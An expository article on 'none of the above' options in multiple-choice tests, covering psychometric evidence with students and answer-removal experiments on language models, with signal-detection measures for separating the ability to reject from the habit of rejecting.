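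A small calculation shows how this can happen. The model and numbers here are invented for illustration and are not the preprint's. Suppose that any two items of the same format correlate at a, and any two of different formats at a lower value c, perhaps because rejecting options takes something that choosing among them does not. If a share w of the test consists of NOTA items, then in a long test the average correlation of an item with the other items is

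ordinary item: (1 − w)a + wc

NOTA item: (1 − w)c + wa

The first minus the second is (1 − 2w)(a − c). Since a is larger than c, the ordinary item does better when w is below one half, and the NOTA item does better when w is above it.

In a 40-item test with a = 0.30 and c = 0.15, where 30 items are ordinary and 10 offer NOTA, an ordinary item correlates at 0.51 with the total of the other 39 items, and a NOTA item at 0.36. An examiner might discard the NOTA items as inferior, even though the two formats are equally good in the model. The two correlations swap when 10 items are ordinary and 30 offer NOTA, and they are equal when there are 20 of each.

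Low discrimination in a mixed test is poor evidence against NOTA items if the aim is to measure whether people can reject every option when none is correct. The total score mostly reflects the ability to pick a right answer from a list, so an item that measures something else will correlate with it less.

The mix probably does not account for every disagreement. NOTA items made up a third of Atalmış and Kingston's test, so under the preprint's rule the ordinary items should have discriminated better, but they found no significant difference. The effect may have been too small for the study to detect. Difficulty also matters, because NOTA can make an easy item discriminate better by making it harder, while making a hard item harder leaves fewer correct answers to separate strong students from weak ones.

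### The case for NOTA

The best-known defence of NOTA is García-Pérez's *In defence of 'none of the above'* (1993). According to Jonsdottir and colleagues, García-Pérez argues that NOTA items are better than conventional ones for estimating ability accurately. Klapproth cites the same paper for the idea that a harder test can measure ability better.

This could work partly because NOTA makes elimination less useful. If the options for the gold question are Ag, Fe, Au and NOTA, a student who rules out silver and iron still has to decide between Au and NOTA. The item can therefore distinguish her from someone who knows the symbol, which the ordinary item cannot. This works only if she believes NOTA could be correct, so it has to be the correct answer often enough.

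Gross (1994) objected that making NOTA the correct answer also gives marks to people who are misinformed, since their wrong answer is missing from the list too. DeVore and colleagues point out that if students avoid NOTA when it is a distractor, a five-option item works like a four-option one and becomes easier to guess. However, they estimated that this avoidance changed the average total score by less than one percentage point on the two physics tests they studied.

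Part of the disagreement is about whether the extra difficulty comes from the subject matter, as García-Pérez's defence requires, or from examinees suspecting a trick. Average p values can't distinguish the two causes, because both lower the score.

### Learning and confidence

A separate objection is that NOTA makes exams worse for learning. Taking a test usually helps people remember the material later, because retrieving a fact strengthens the memory of it. Psychologists call this the testing effect. Odegard and Koen (2007) found that having NOTA as the correct answer can undermine it. *Retrieval Blocking Supports the Testing Effect with All-of-the-Above Questions* (Paneerselvam, 2015) cites this result as an example of how a badly built question can harm later performance. A student who correctly chooses NOTA has read several wrong answers and never seen the right one. According to WashU's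 *For better multiple-choice tests, avoid tricky questions, study finds* (2018), Butler (2018) advises teachers to leave "none of the above" and "all of the above" out of tests that should both assess students and help them learn.

The explanation applies mainly to NOTA-keyed items, because a NOTA-distractor item still displays the right answer. Feedback may also repair much of the damage, since Butler and Roediger (2008) found that it reduces the harm students can suffer from seeing wrong answers on multiple-choice tests in general. The Icelandic system explained the correct answer after every question, and Jonsdottir and colleagues conclude, based partly on García-Pérez's arguments, that including NOTA in such drills is a good thing. They did not compare how much students remembered afterwards, so their data are not evidence against Odegard and Koen's finding. If an exam's only purpose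 is to measure what people know, a loss of later learning harms the students but does not make the score less valid.

Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, found that NOTA as a distractor harmed neither performance nor confidence when students rated their confidence item by item. Asked afterwards, the same students said they had felt less confident on the NOTA items, but they may have been reporting a belief about NOTA more than their experience of it. Little did not test NOTA as the correct answer, where students have the most reason to worry because the answer they know is not among the options.

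### Do people tend to choose NOTA?

*A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses* cites Frary and García-Pérez as finding that students choose NOTA more often than other distractors when it is wrong, and credits Butler with the hypothesis that students have a general tendency to choose NOTA whatever the question. Klapproth's data fit this hypothesis. When NOTA was a distractor in version B, students chose it in 33.6% of their answers, almost as often as the right option, and it made up more than half of all wrong answers.

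DeVore and colleagues found the opposite in a much larger sample. They analysed answers to the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of Newtonian mechanics, using more than 6,000 sets from before students took the course and a similar number from after it. Each question has four distractors, so the average distractor attracts 25% of the wrong answers. NOTA attracted 5.8% before the course and 3.4% after it, while the other three averaged about 32% each.

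The test's distractors were written to match common misconceptions about physics, so a student who holds one has no reason to choose NOTA. To check this, DeVore and colleagues looked at two semesters in which students had marked each answer as sure or guessed. Before the course, NOTA made up 3.6% of the wrong answers that students were sure of and 8.5% of those they had guessed. Misconceptions therefore explain part of the avoidance, but even when guessing, students chose NOTA far less often than chance would predict. NOTA was also usually the last option, which students chose less often in general. In questions written by the course's teachers, the last of five options made up 14.1% of wrong answers when it was an ordinary distractor and 9.3% when it was NOTA.

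The physics results are based on a looser definition of NOTA. DeVore and colleagues counted options such as "not enough information is given to answer the question" as NOTA, and some of these options included an incorrect explanation. A student could reject one of those because its physics was wrong, without having any view about NOTA.

Students who rule out distractors can also seem to prefer NOTA when they don't. Suppose an item offers the key, two distractors and NOTA. If students guess blindly, NOTA gets a third of the wrong answers. If each student rules out one distractor and guesses among the other three options, NOTA gets half, which is close to the 54% in Klapproth's version B. The theoretical preprint likewise predicts an "apparent selection effect" from guessing on NOTA-keyed items, which offsets some of their extra difficulty.

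The James Madison dissertation tested the hypothesis directly, which its abstract says no earlier study had done. Controlling for ability, it compared item difficulty between people who took a test with "none of the above" (NOTA) and people who took one without it. It also tested for a tendency to select NOTA. The results were mixed.

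## What a correct rejection shows about the test-taker

A student who has no general preference for "none of the above" (NOTA) and considers every option on its merits can still choose NOTA correctly for a bad reason. The table shows four lines of thought that lead to NOTA when the gold question offers Ag, Fe, Cu and NOTA. The last column shows what each student would probably do if the tester put Au back in place of Cu.

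| How the student reaches NOTA | What she thinks | Her choice once Au is in the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works out the answer and cannot find it | "It's Au, and Au isn't here" | Au |
| Refutes every option | "Those are silver, iron and copper" | Au or NOTA, since she can refute only Ag and Fe |
| Finds every option unfamiliar | "I've never seen any of these" | Probably NOTA again |
| Holds a wrong belief that matches no option | "It's Go, and Go isn't here" | NOTA again |

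A student who recalls that gold's symbol is Au and a student who rules out all three listed symbols have both established that none of them is right. The second student may not know gold's symbol. That matters if the exam tests knowledge of chemical symbols, but not if it tests whether students notice that the correct answer is missing.

A rejection based on unfamiliarity is harder to judge, because it is only sound if the test-taker knows the valid options well. A chemist who has never seen the symbol Qz can safely reject it because she knows all the real symbols, but a beginner who has never seen Ag, the symbol for silver, can't conclude anything from that.

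Students who recall the right answer and students who believe a wrong one both choose NOTA when they can't find their answer among the options. Gross's objection concerned the second, misinformed group. Calculations make the problem worse, because a slip in arithmetic often produces a number that isn't among the options. On an ordinary item, a student who sees this knows to check her working, but on a NOTA-keyed item she can choose NOTA and get the mark despite her error.

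A tester can ask everyone who chooses NOTA to write down the right answer. This identifies the student who thinks gold's symbol is Go, but it also fails the student who used sound reasoning to rule out every option without knowing the symbol. Giving the item both with and without Au as an option is fairer to her, though she may still hesitate between Au and NOTA.

### Taking the best option or testing each one

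All four students asked whether any option was good enough. Psychologists call this absolute judgement, in which a test-taker accepts an option only if it meets a standard. In relative judgement, the test-taker picks the best option available. Both usually lead to the same answer on an ordinary item, but when the right option is missing, a test-taker using relative judgement still picks one of the wrong ones. It is also unclear how they would compare NOTA with the other options, because NOTA is a statement about those options and not another candidate for gold's symbol.

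Psychologists have studied this distinction in police line-ups. A witness looks at several people and says which, if any, committed the crime. If the police have the wrong suspect, the culprit is not in the line-up and the witness should pick nobody. A witness who relies on relative judgement will instead pick whoever looks most like the culprit.

Willing (2013), in *Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice*, a dissertation on exam formats, describes a procedure meant to prevent this. In a sequential line-up, the witness sees one person at a time and must decide about each before seeing the next. She may think the third person looks more like the culprit than the second did, but she can't know whether the fourth will look even more like him. Willing describes the research comparing sequential with ordinary line-ups as equivocal. Such comparisons are hard to interpret partly because a new procedure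 might just make witnesses more cautious, so that they pick fewer innocent people but also miss more culprits.

Willing also warns against applying line-up results directly to exams, partly because an exam item, unlike a line-up, always contains a solution. Removing the correct option eliminates that difference, but a test-taker can still often work out the answer before looking at the options, whereas a witness has only her memory of a face.

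### Does a lower score show memorisation?

Some researchers have drawn a stronger conclusion from answer removal. They argue that if a language model's score falls when NOTA replaces the right option, the model had memorised answers instead of reasoning. The argument has five steps:

1. A model that has memorised a question associates its wording with the wording of the right answer.
2. "None of the other answers" has no such association with any particular question, so memory cannot lead the model to it.
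3. The model can therefore choose it correctly only by understanding the question and ruling out the other options.
4. The question itself has not changed, so a model that reasoned its way to the original answer should still get it right.
5. A fall in score therefore shows that the model had relied on memory.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues base this argument on tests in English and Spanish. They used MMLU, which is public, and UNED-Access 2024, a set of 1,003 university-entrance questions that had never been public. On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private test. A drop from 80% to 40%, for example, counts as a 50% loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40% on the English MMLU, and o3-mini from 89% to 65%.

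In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions after writing out their reasoning. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-R1's correct answers fell from 63 to 57, o3-mini's from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 55 to 29.

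The larger falls are too big to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1's is less certain. Bedi and colleagues call it statistically significant, but with a net loss of six questions, it would be significant under an exact version of their test only if no question had gone from wrong to right. Their confidence intervals don't help, because every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74, as if they were calculated from 74 questions instead of 68.

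Even where scores clearly fall after the correct answer is removed, two steps of the argument are doubtful: that memory can't lead a model to "none of the above" (NOTA), and that a high score therefore proves reasoning. A model that has memorised Au as the symbol for gold can look for Au, see that it is missing and choose NOTA without knowing anything about silver or iron.

The fourth step fails because the altered item requires something new. Suppose a model compares four treatments and correctly works out which one suits the patient best. Its reasoning may be excellent, but if that treatment is removed, the same comparison leads to the second best. DiBattista's team found a similar fall among students and didn't conclude that the students had memorised the exam.

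Sánchez Salido and colleagues offer a rival explanation. Models may have learned to avoid "none of the above" because it is common in multiple-choice questions but usually isn't the right answer. Six of the 16 models in their results scored below 25% on the English MMLU after answer removal, worse than blind guessing. Losing access to memorised answers can't explain this by itself, because a model that remembers nothing could still get about 25% by guessing.

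The effect can be large. The smallest model tested, Leniachat-Gemma-2B, scored 32% on the original questions and 3% on the altered ones, a loss of 91%, the biggest on this test. Blind guessing gives 25%, so a model could reach 32% by knowing or remembering about 9% of the answers and guessing the rest. If it lost those 9% and kept guessing, it would score about 23%. By this simple estimate, the other 20 points of the fall come from avoiding NOTA. Yet by the memorisation argument, Leniachat would be the heaviest memoriser in the study, even though it knew almost none of the answers, and Llama 2 7B, which lost 28%, would be a better reasoner than GPT-4o, which lost 31%.

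Defective items explain less of the fall in scores. The classifier of Elhady and colleagues suggests that a fifth of the MMLU questions still had a defensible answer after the replacement. If so, a perfect test-taker would lose a fifth of its marks, far less than the 57% fall. Bedi and colleagues still found large falls after discarding 32 of their 100 questions.

The prompts may matter more, because Sánchez Salido and colleagues asked for only the letter of the answer, which left most models no room to check the options one by one. The two models trained to reason before they answer, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, lost the least on the English MMLU. They may have memorised less, but it is equally possible that only they had a chance to notice the missing answer.

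Comparing the public and private tests gives better evidence for memorisation. Models are more likely to have seen MMLU's questions in training, and their scores fell more on it. But the two tests also differ in subjects and number of options. The researchers removed a fourth option, "None of the other answers", that almost all the private test's psychology questions originally had, which raises the chance of guessing correctly to one in three.

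Translation allows a cleaner check, because it keeps the questions the same. If memory were the cause, models should lose more in the original language, where they are more likely to have met the exact wording. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report that they did, but their own averages go slightly the other way on both tests:

| Test | Average loss, original language | Average loss, translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
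| MMLU | 56.9% (English) | 58.4% (Spanish) |
| UNED-Access 2024 | 49.8% (Spanish) | 50.2% (English) |

The differences are too small to count against memorisation, but they don't support it either.

### Evidence that models pick the least incorrect option

Relative judgement would explain the same falls without involving memory. Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) for models from LLaMA 2 13B to ChatGPT-4o. To exclude lucky answers, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then asked the model about those questions in other ways.

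Each option was first turned into a yes-or-no question. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97% of the right options from MMLU but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. ChatGPT-4o accepted 95% and rejected 73%. So both models often accepted wrong options that they had never chosen when the right one was also listed.

Relative judgement predicts this pattern, but a general readiness to say yes would also produce it. Wang and colleagues also compared how confident the open models were when they accepted right and wrong options, and found that confidence in the wrong ones was at least 84% as high. The comparison is little help in estimating how often models accept wrong options, because the wrong-option figure covers only cases in which they did.

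The researchers also asked the models to select every option that might be correct on questions they had originally got wrong. When ChatGPT-4o selected several options from an MMLU question, it included the right one 90% of the time and its own earlier wrong choice 91% of the time. The model had apparently treated both as plausible but ranked the wrong one higher.

The experiments with no right option help to separate relative judgement from a dislike of NOTA. When NOTA replaced the right option in MMLU questions that ChatGPT-4o had always solved, the model chose it 60% of the time. After the researchers showed it solved examples in which NOTA was correct, this rose to 69%. ChatGPT-3.5 went from 24% to 49%. The examples did not change what the models remembered about the questions, so the models' expectations about NOTA must have played a part. (Not every model improved. LLaMA 2 13B fell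 from 17% to 7%.)

But the models also had difficulties unrelated to their expectations about NOTA. In another version, Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with meaningless symbols and told the models they could reply "no answer". ChatGPT-4o gave that reply to 60% of the MMLU questions and ChatGPT-4o-mini to 33%. No option read "none of the above", so the models should have done much better if that phrase had been their only difficulty.

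### Questions the model had already solved

Kim and Jung's study gives the most detailed picture of newer models. They gave each model 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions three times. They then deleted the correct option from each question, and the model could choose one of the remaining nine or reply ABSTAIN. The prompt included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct and a scoring rule of 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

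The main measure counts only the questions that a model answered correctly all three times. Someone guessing at random among ten options would pass this filter once in a thousand questions, so not knowing the answer can explain very little of the results on the remaining questions.

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Abstained after removal, all questions | Questions always solved | Chose a wrong option on those |
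| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 847 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 1,025 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 1,080 | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 1,068 | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 83.8% | 1,046 | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 81.1% | 1,004 | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 1,051 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 1,032 | 27.6% |
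| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 726 | 45.5% |

In a typical run, GPT-5 chose a wrong option about 130 times, and about 110 of those choices were on questions it had always solved. For GPT-4.1-nano the figures are roughly 580 and 330, so a larger share of its errors may have come from not knowing the answer.

Two replies from GPT-5-mini show how a model can solve a problem and still choose a wrong option. The question asked for the sum of an infinite series, and the model calculated about 1.58198 both times. It chose 1.581, the option marked correct, when that was listed. When it was not, the model chose 1.618 and explained that this was the closest choice. This is relative judgement, but the original item also required accepting a near match, because the sum rounds to 1.582.

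The other question asked for the smallest number of points that guarantees a certain pattern in a network. GPT-5-mini found the right number, 3, and noted that "3 is not among the choices". It then recalled a related problem whose answer is 6 and concluded that "the intended answer must be 6". The model had noticed that the answer was missing, which is what the item is meant to test, but it failed because it assumed that the examiner had made a mistake and tried to correct it. Kim and Jung chose these replies as illustrations and did not count how often each kind occurred, but the replies are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model fails after answer removal because it never reasoned.

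The assumption that an answer must be there also shows up under different instructions. Kim and Jung tried three sets. In one, they gave the model only the scoring rule and told it to maximise its expected score. In another, they told it to abstain if unsure. In the third, which came from the main experiment, they told it to abstain if no choice was correct. The table gives the share of always-solved questions on which each model then chose a wrong option.

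| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none … is correct" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

A one-sentence instruction cut Gemini 3.0 Flash's failures by more than two thirds. It can't have changed the model's memory or its skill at mathematics, so most of those failures came from how the model understood the task. The instruction about being unsure worked less well because a model that has solved the problem is sure of its answer.

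With deductions of 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong option, no model's failure rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Kim and Jung take this as a sign that the failures do not depend on the size of the penalty. But all three penalties are mild next to the 4 points for a correct answer. Even with a 2-point deduction, choosing an option raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Choosing could therefore be reasonable for a model with a confident guess about which answer the examiner intended. An experiment with a deduction of 20 points would be more informative.

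Some models failed much more often when they couldn't write out their reasoning. When Kim and Jung asked for the answer without an explanation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option on 69.5% of the questions it had always solved under that prompt, compared with 13.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. Its accuracy on the original questions also dropped, from 96.5% to 55.4%. GPT-5-mini's failure rate barely changed (13.4% compared with 12.8%). Large losses under letter-only prompts, such as those Sánchez Salido and colleagues used, may therefore partly reflect the prompt.

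Results on mathematics questions may also overstate the models' ability to recognise that no option is correct, because the models can calculate an answer and then look for it among the options. On 340 four-option MMLU questions from various subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had always solved, and Qwen3-8B for 32.7%. Kim and Jung caution that this is not a controlled comparison, since the two tests differ in subject, size and number of options.

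Comparing models is harder than the first table suggests, because each has its own set of always-solved questions. GPT-4.1-nano's 726 are probably easier than average, and nobody knows how it would have handled a missing answer on the others. Even so, there is a large gap between GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5. GPT-5 always solved all but 38 of the 1,118 questions, so its set includes at least 688 of GPT-4.1-nano's 726. Even if all of GPT-5's failures on missing answers fell on those shared questions, its failure rate there would be about 16%, while GPT-4.1-nano's would be at least about 42%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash are one point apart, which is too close to rank them this way. The models should be scored again on the questions that all of them always solved.

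Qwen3-8B's first place is the least secure result. Only 77% of its replies after answer removal were usable, and Kim and Jung excluded the rest, most of which never finished. It abstained on 68% of all questions, but the true figure could be as high as 91%, depending on how the excluded replies would have ended. GPT-5's result is limited because Kim and Jung ran it at low reasoning effort.

Kim and Jung offered ABSTAIN only after removing the correct option, so they could not measure how often a model abstains when a valid answer is present. The instruction that helped Gemini 3.0 Flash so much may have made it better at recognising a missing answer, or just more likely to abstain whether or not an answer is missing.

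### Showing the options one at a time

If relative judgement is the problem, a tester can try to prevent it. Discrete-option multiple-choice testing, which Foster and Miller proposed in 2009, works much like a sequential line-up. A computer shows the question about gold with a single option, say Ag, and asks whether it is right. If the student correctly says no, the computer shows another option, chosen at random, and she can't go back. The item ends when she accepts any option or rejects the right one.

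Willing tested the format in experiments with 4,911 participants. The scores were about as reliable and valid as those from ordinary multiple choice. Participants preferred ordinary multiple choice and found this format harder, though they also thought it required a deeper understanding of the subject.

Items were harder the later the right option appeared, and also when the most tempting distractor came before it. Absolute judgement would produce this pattern, because each distractor shown before the right option is another chance to make a mistake. Willing cites a similar result from Clark and Davey (2005), who found that witnesses at line-ups made more mistaken identifications when they saw someone very similar to the culprit before the culprit himself.

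The format does not completely remove relative judgement. A student who knows that each item has four options and that one is right can reject three and accept the fourth without any idea whether it is correct. A tester can prevent this by including some items with no right option, so that the last option might also be wrong.

A sequential test also makes the score depend on how strict the student is. Papenberg, who worked with Willing in Düsseldorf, found that people who are reluctant to accept options get higher scores. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a student accepts a right option with probability h and any given wrong option with probability f. With four options in random order, her chance of answering the item correctly is

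h/4 × [1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + (1 − f)³]

Each of the four terms in the brackets corresponds to one possible position of the right option, and the power of (1 − f) is the chance that the test-taker has rejected every distractor before the right option. If the tester removes the right option, the test-taker must reject all three distractors to answer correctly, which has probability (1 − f)³.

The table compares three invented students. They have practically the same sensitivity, which is the ability to tell right options from wrong ones, and differ only in how sure they must be before they accept an option.

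| Student | Accepts a right option (h) | Accepts a wrong option (f) | Score on ordinary items | Score after answer removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 95% | 40% | 52% | 22% |
| Moderate | 80% | 15% | 64% | 61% |
| Strict | 50% | 3% | 48% | 91% |

On ordinary items, reluctance to accept an option helps only up to a point, because a student who is too strict also rejects right options. Papenberg's finding therefore makes sense if most people are on the lenient side. On items with no right option, being stricter never lowers the score. The strict student scores four times as high as the lenient one without knowing any more chemistry, and a student who rejected everything would score 100%.

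## Separating the ability to reject from the habit of rejecting

The student who rejects everything scores 100% only because no item on that test has a right option. On a test that mixes items whose correct answer is "none of the above" (NOTA) with items that list the right answer, her score is the share of items keyed NOTA. The table compares her with two other students on four-option items that all offer NOTA. One knows every answer but never chooses NOTA, so she picks a wrong option whenever the right one is missing. The other guesses at random.

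| Items in which NOTA is the key | Always chooses NOTA | Knows every answer, never chooses NOTA | Guesses blindly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| A quarter | 25% | 75% | 25% |

Changing how often "none of the above" (NOTA) is the correct answer does not solve the problem. When NOTA is correct in a quarter of the items, a student who always chooses it does no better than guessing, but one who never chooses it still scores 75%. When it is correct in half of them, both students score 50%, and a teacher cannot tell from the score alone which habit a student has.

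A test of rejection therefore needs control items, meaning sound items that offer NOTA in the same way, and a separate score for each kind. A tester who publishes only an overall score should at least state the keyed share, the proportion of items in which NOTA is the key. If that share is k, then

overall score = kH + (1 − k)A

where H is the hit rate, the share of NOTA-keyed items that the test-taker rejects, and A is the accuracy on the control items. Sánchez Salido and colleagues made NOTA the key in every item, so k was 1 and a model could have scored 100% without reading the questions.

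### What an overall score hides

Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, measured how the keyed share affects scores. They showed eight models photographs of crops and asked each model to choose among up to four labels, NOTA and "I don't know". They withheld the right label in 30% of the items, then recalculated the scores for shares of 10% and 50%. One model's accuracy moved by 7.7 percentage points and the top models changed order, although every model's answers were the same. By the formula, changing k by 0.2 changes the score by 0.2 × (H − A), so that model's two accuracies must have been about 38 points apart.

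WiCkeD, a program by Elhady and colleagues, replaces a randomly chosen option with "none of the above" (NOTA), so NOTA is the correct answer in about a quarter of altered items with four options and a tenth of those with ten. Across six benchmarks, the average score of 18 models fell from 70.8% on the original items to 58.5% on the altered ones. Elhady and colleagues report one figure per model, which combines the items where NOTA was right with those where it was wrong.

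An average loss of twelve points can hide a much larger loss on NOTA-keyed items, as the results of Tam and colleagues show. Their models averaged 0.350 on NOTA-keyed items and 0.674 on NOTA-distractor items. Weighting these averages by WiCkeD's proportions for four-option items gives 0.25 × 0.350 + 0.75 × 0.674 = 0.593. Compared with 0.738 on standard items, the overall loss would be 14.5 points, although the models lost 39 points on the NOTA-keyed items.

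Opposite weaknesses can produce the same average loss. If NOTA is the key in a quarter of the items, a model that loses 48 points on those items and nothing elsewhere loses 12 overall. A model that answers those items perfectly but loses 16 points on the rest because it chooses NOTA too readily also loses 12 overall.

This makes WiCkeD's changes in ranking hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B scored two points below Llama 3.1 70B on the original benchmarks and twelve below on the altered ones. Elhady and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning do better on the altered versions, which may be true, but the two models may also differ in how readily they choose NOTA. The prompts could have influenced this. Each contained five solved examples, and the chance that at least one had NOTA as the key was 76% with four options but only 41% with ten.

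Tam and colleagues tested models both with NOTA as the correct answer and with NOTA as a distractor, so their results allow a better comparison. On NOTA-keyed items alone, the small Qwen2.5-3B (0.405) looks slightly better than Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.384). On NOTA-distractor items, Haiku scores 0.821 and Qwen 0.661. Some of that gap reflects differences in knowledge, since Haiku also scores higher on the standard items. But Qwen's score drops more when NOTA replaces a distractor (10 points against 6), which suggests that it chooses NOTA more readily. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score on NOTA-keyed items, 0.657, and still scored 0.852 when NOTA was wrong, so a general tendency to choose NOTA cannot explain its lead.

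The fall on NOTA-keyed items also varied by subject, from 18% in college mathematics to 66.3% in business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest this is because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem but has to compare the options in ethics. Ethics questions are also more likely to still have a defensible option after the correct answer is removed, and the paper's agreement figures are too inconsistent to show how many did.

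### Sensitivity and bias

If one model rejects more of the invalid items than another but also more of the sound ones, it may be better at telling them apart, or it may just reject more readily. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Psychologists first used it to study perception, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in memory research, lie detection and medical diagnosis.

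The theory needs two rates, H and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of sound items that the test-taker wrongly rejects. F does not count other errors on sound items, such as choosing Ag when the correct answer, Au, is in the list.

Suppose that a test-taker feels some degree of suspicion that each item has no valid answer, and rejects the item when her suspicion exceeds a threshold t. For valid items, her suspicion is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For invalid items, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is d′, which is her sensitivity. If d′ is 0, the two distributions are identical and she cannot tell invalid items from valid ones.

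Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A threshold that leaves a share F of the sound items above it must lie at t = −z(F). The same threshold leaves a share H of the invalid items above it, so t = d′ − z(H). Setting the two equal gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The neutral place for the threshold is halfway between the two curves, at d′/2. The response bias c is the distance of the threshold from that point:

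c = t − d′/2 = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A positive c means the test-taker is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means she rejects readily. The table shows three invented students with the same sensitivity.

| Student | Hit rate (H) | False-alarm rate (F) | H − F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reluctant | 31% | 7% | 24 points | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 1 | 0 |
| Ready | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 1 | −1 |

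On a test made up only of invalid items, these students would score 31%, 69% and 93%. Subtracting F from H would not fully correct for this, because the neutral student would still score higher than the other two, who are just as good at telling valid items from invalid ones.

Some tests yield a graded response, such as the probability that a model gives to NOTA. A tester can then plot H against F at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen invalid item gets a stronger "no valid answer" response than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for a test-taker with no ability to tell them apart and 1 for a perfect one. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, the area equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so a d′ of 1 corresponds to 0.76. If each item gets only a yes-or-no decision,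 the area reduces to (1 + H − F)/2, which follows from identities in *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026), and it then has the same weakness as H − F.

The graded measure can reveal an ability that a model's choices hide. Suppose a model gives NOTA a probability of 2% when the right option is missing and 0.1% when it is present. The model never chooses NOTA, yet its probabilities perfectly separate the two kinds of item. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six video question-answering models usually gave NOTA a probability close to zero even when it was right. These low probabilities show strong reluctance to choose NOTA, but they do not by themselves show that the models cannot tell the items apart. The models' confidence in their chosen option is better evidence of poor discrimination, because it barely fell when the right option was removed.

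### When the formulas mislead

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion is normally distributed for both kinds of item, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal spread is especially doubtful, and that one pair of rates is not enough to test it. Collecting graded responses makes it possible to test this assumption.

The assumption of equal spread will often fail for invalid items, because some are blatantly defective and others subtly so. Suppose suspicion has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for sound items, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for invalid ones. At a threshold of 0, H is 77%, F is 50% and d′ is 0.75. At a threshold of 2, H is 40%, F is 2.3% and d′ is 1.75. The test-taker's measured sensitivity has more than doubled, even though she has only become more cautious.

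Suspicion may also be all-or-nothing. A student might either know that gold is Au or have no idea. Suppose she knows half of the answers and handles those items correctly, and chooses NOTA on a fraction g of the others. Then H = 0.5 + 0.5g and F = 0.5g, so H − F is 0.5 whatever her habit, but d′ falls from 1.77 when g is 10% to 1.35 when g is 50%. Since testers rarely know which description fits, they should always publish both H and F so that readers can calculate either measure.

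A tester who can vary the strength of the evidence by degrees can also separate the ability to reject from the habit of rejecting by plotting how often a model's output is yes against that strength. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does this for models that must decide when to act, taking the steepness of the curve as sensitivity and its crossing point as the threshold.

z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. The usual correction, called log-linear, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate. In simulations, it produced smaller errors than the main alternative, which replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items.

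The corrected figure still depends heavily on the length of the test. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 answered 20 flawed engineering problems about beams and 20 valid versions. Under the ordinary answer format, it rejected 3 of the flawed problems and none of the valid ones. The log-linear correction gives a d′ of 1.0. If the test had contained 2,000 problems of each kind and produced the same percentages, d′ would have been 2.4. The result clearly shows a reluctance to reject, but 20 problems of each kind are too few to reveal much about sensitivity.

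Cacioli's work on a related problem suggests how many items a tester needs. He asked models whether they wanted to keep or withdraw each answer, and checked for blanket habits before interpreting the results. A model that keeps all of its wrong answers must make at least 35 errors before the confidence interval shows that it keeps more than 90%. By the same calculation, a test needs at least 35 sound items, with no false alarms, to show that the false-alarm rate F is below 10%, and about 380 to show that it is below 1%.

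### Telling a model to check the premises

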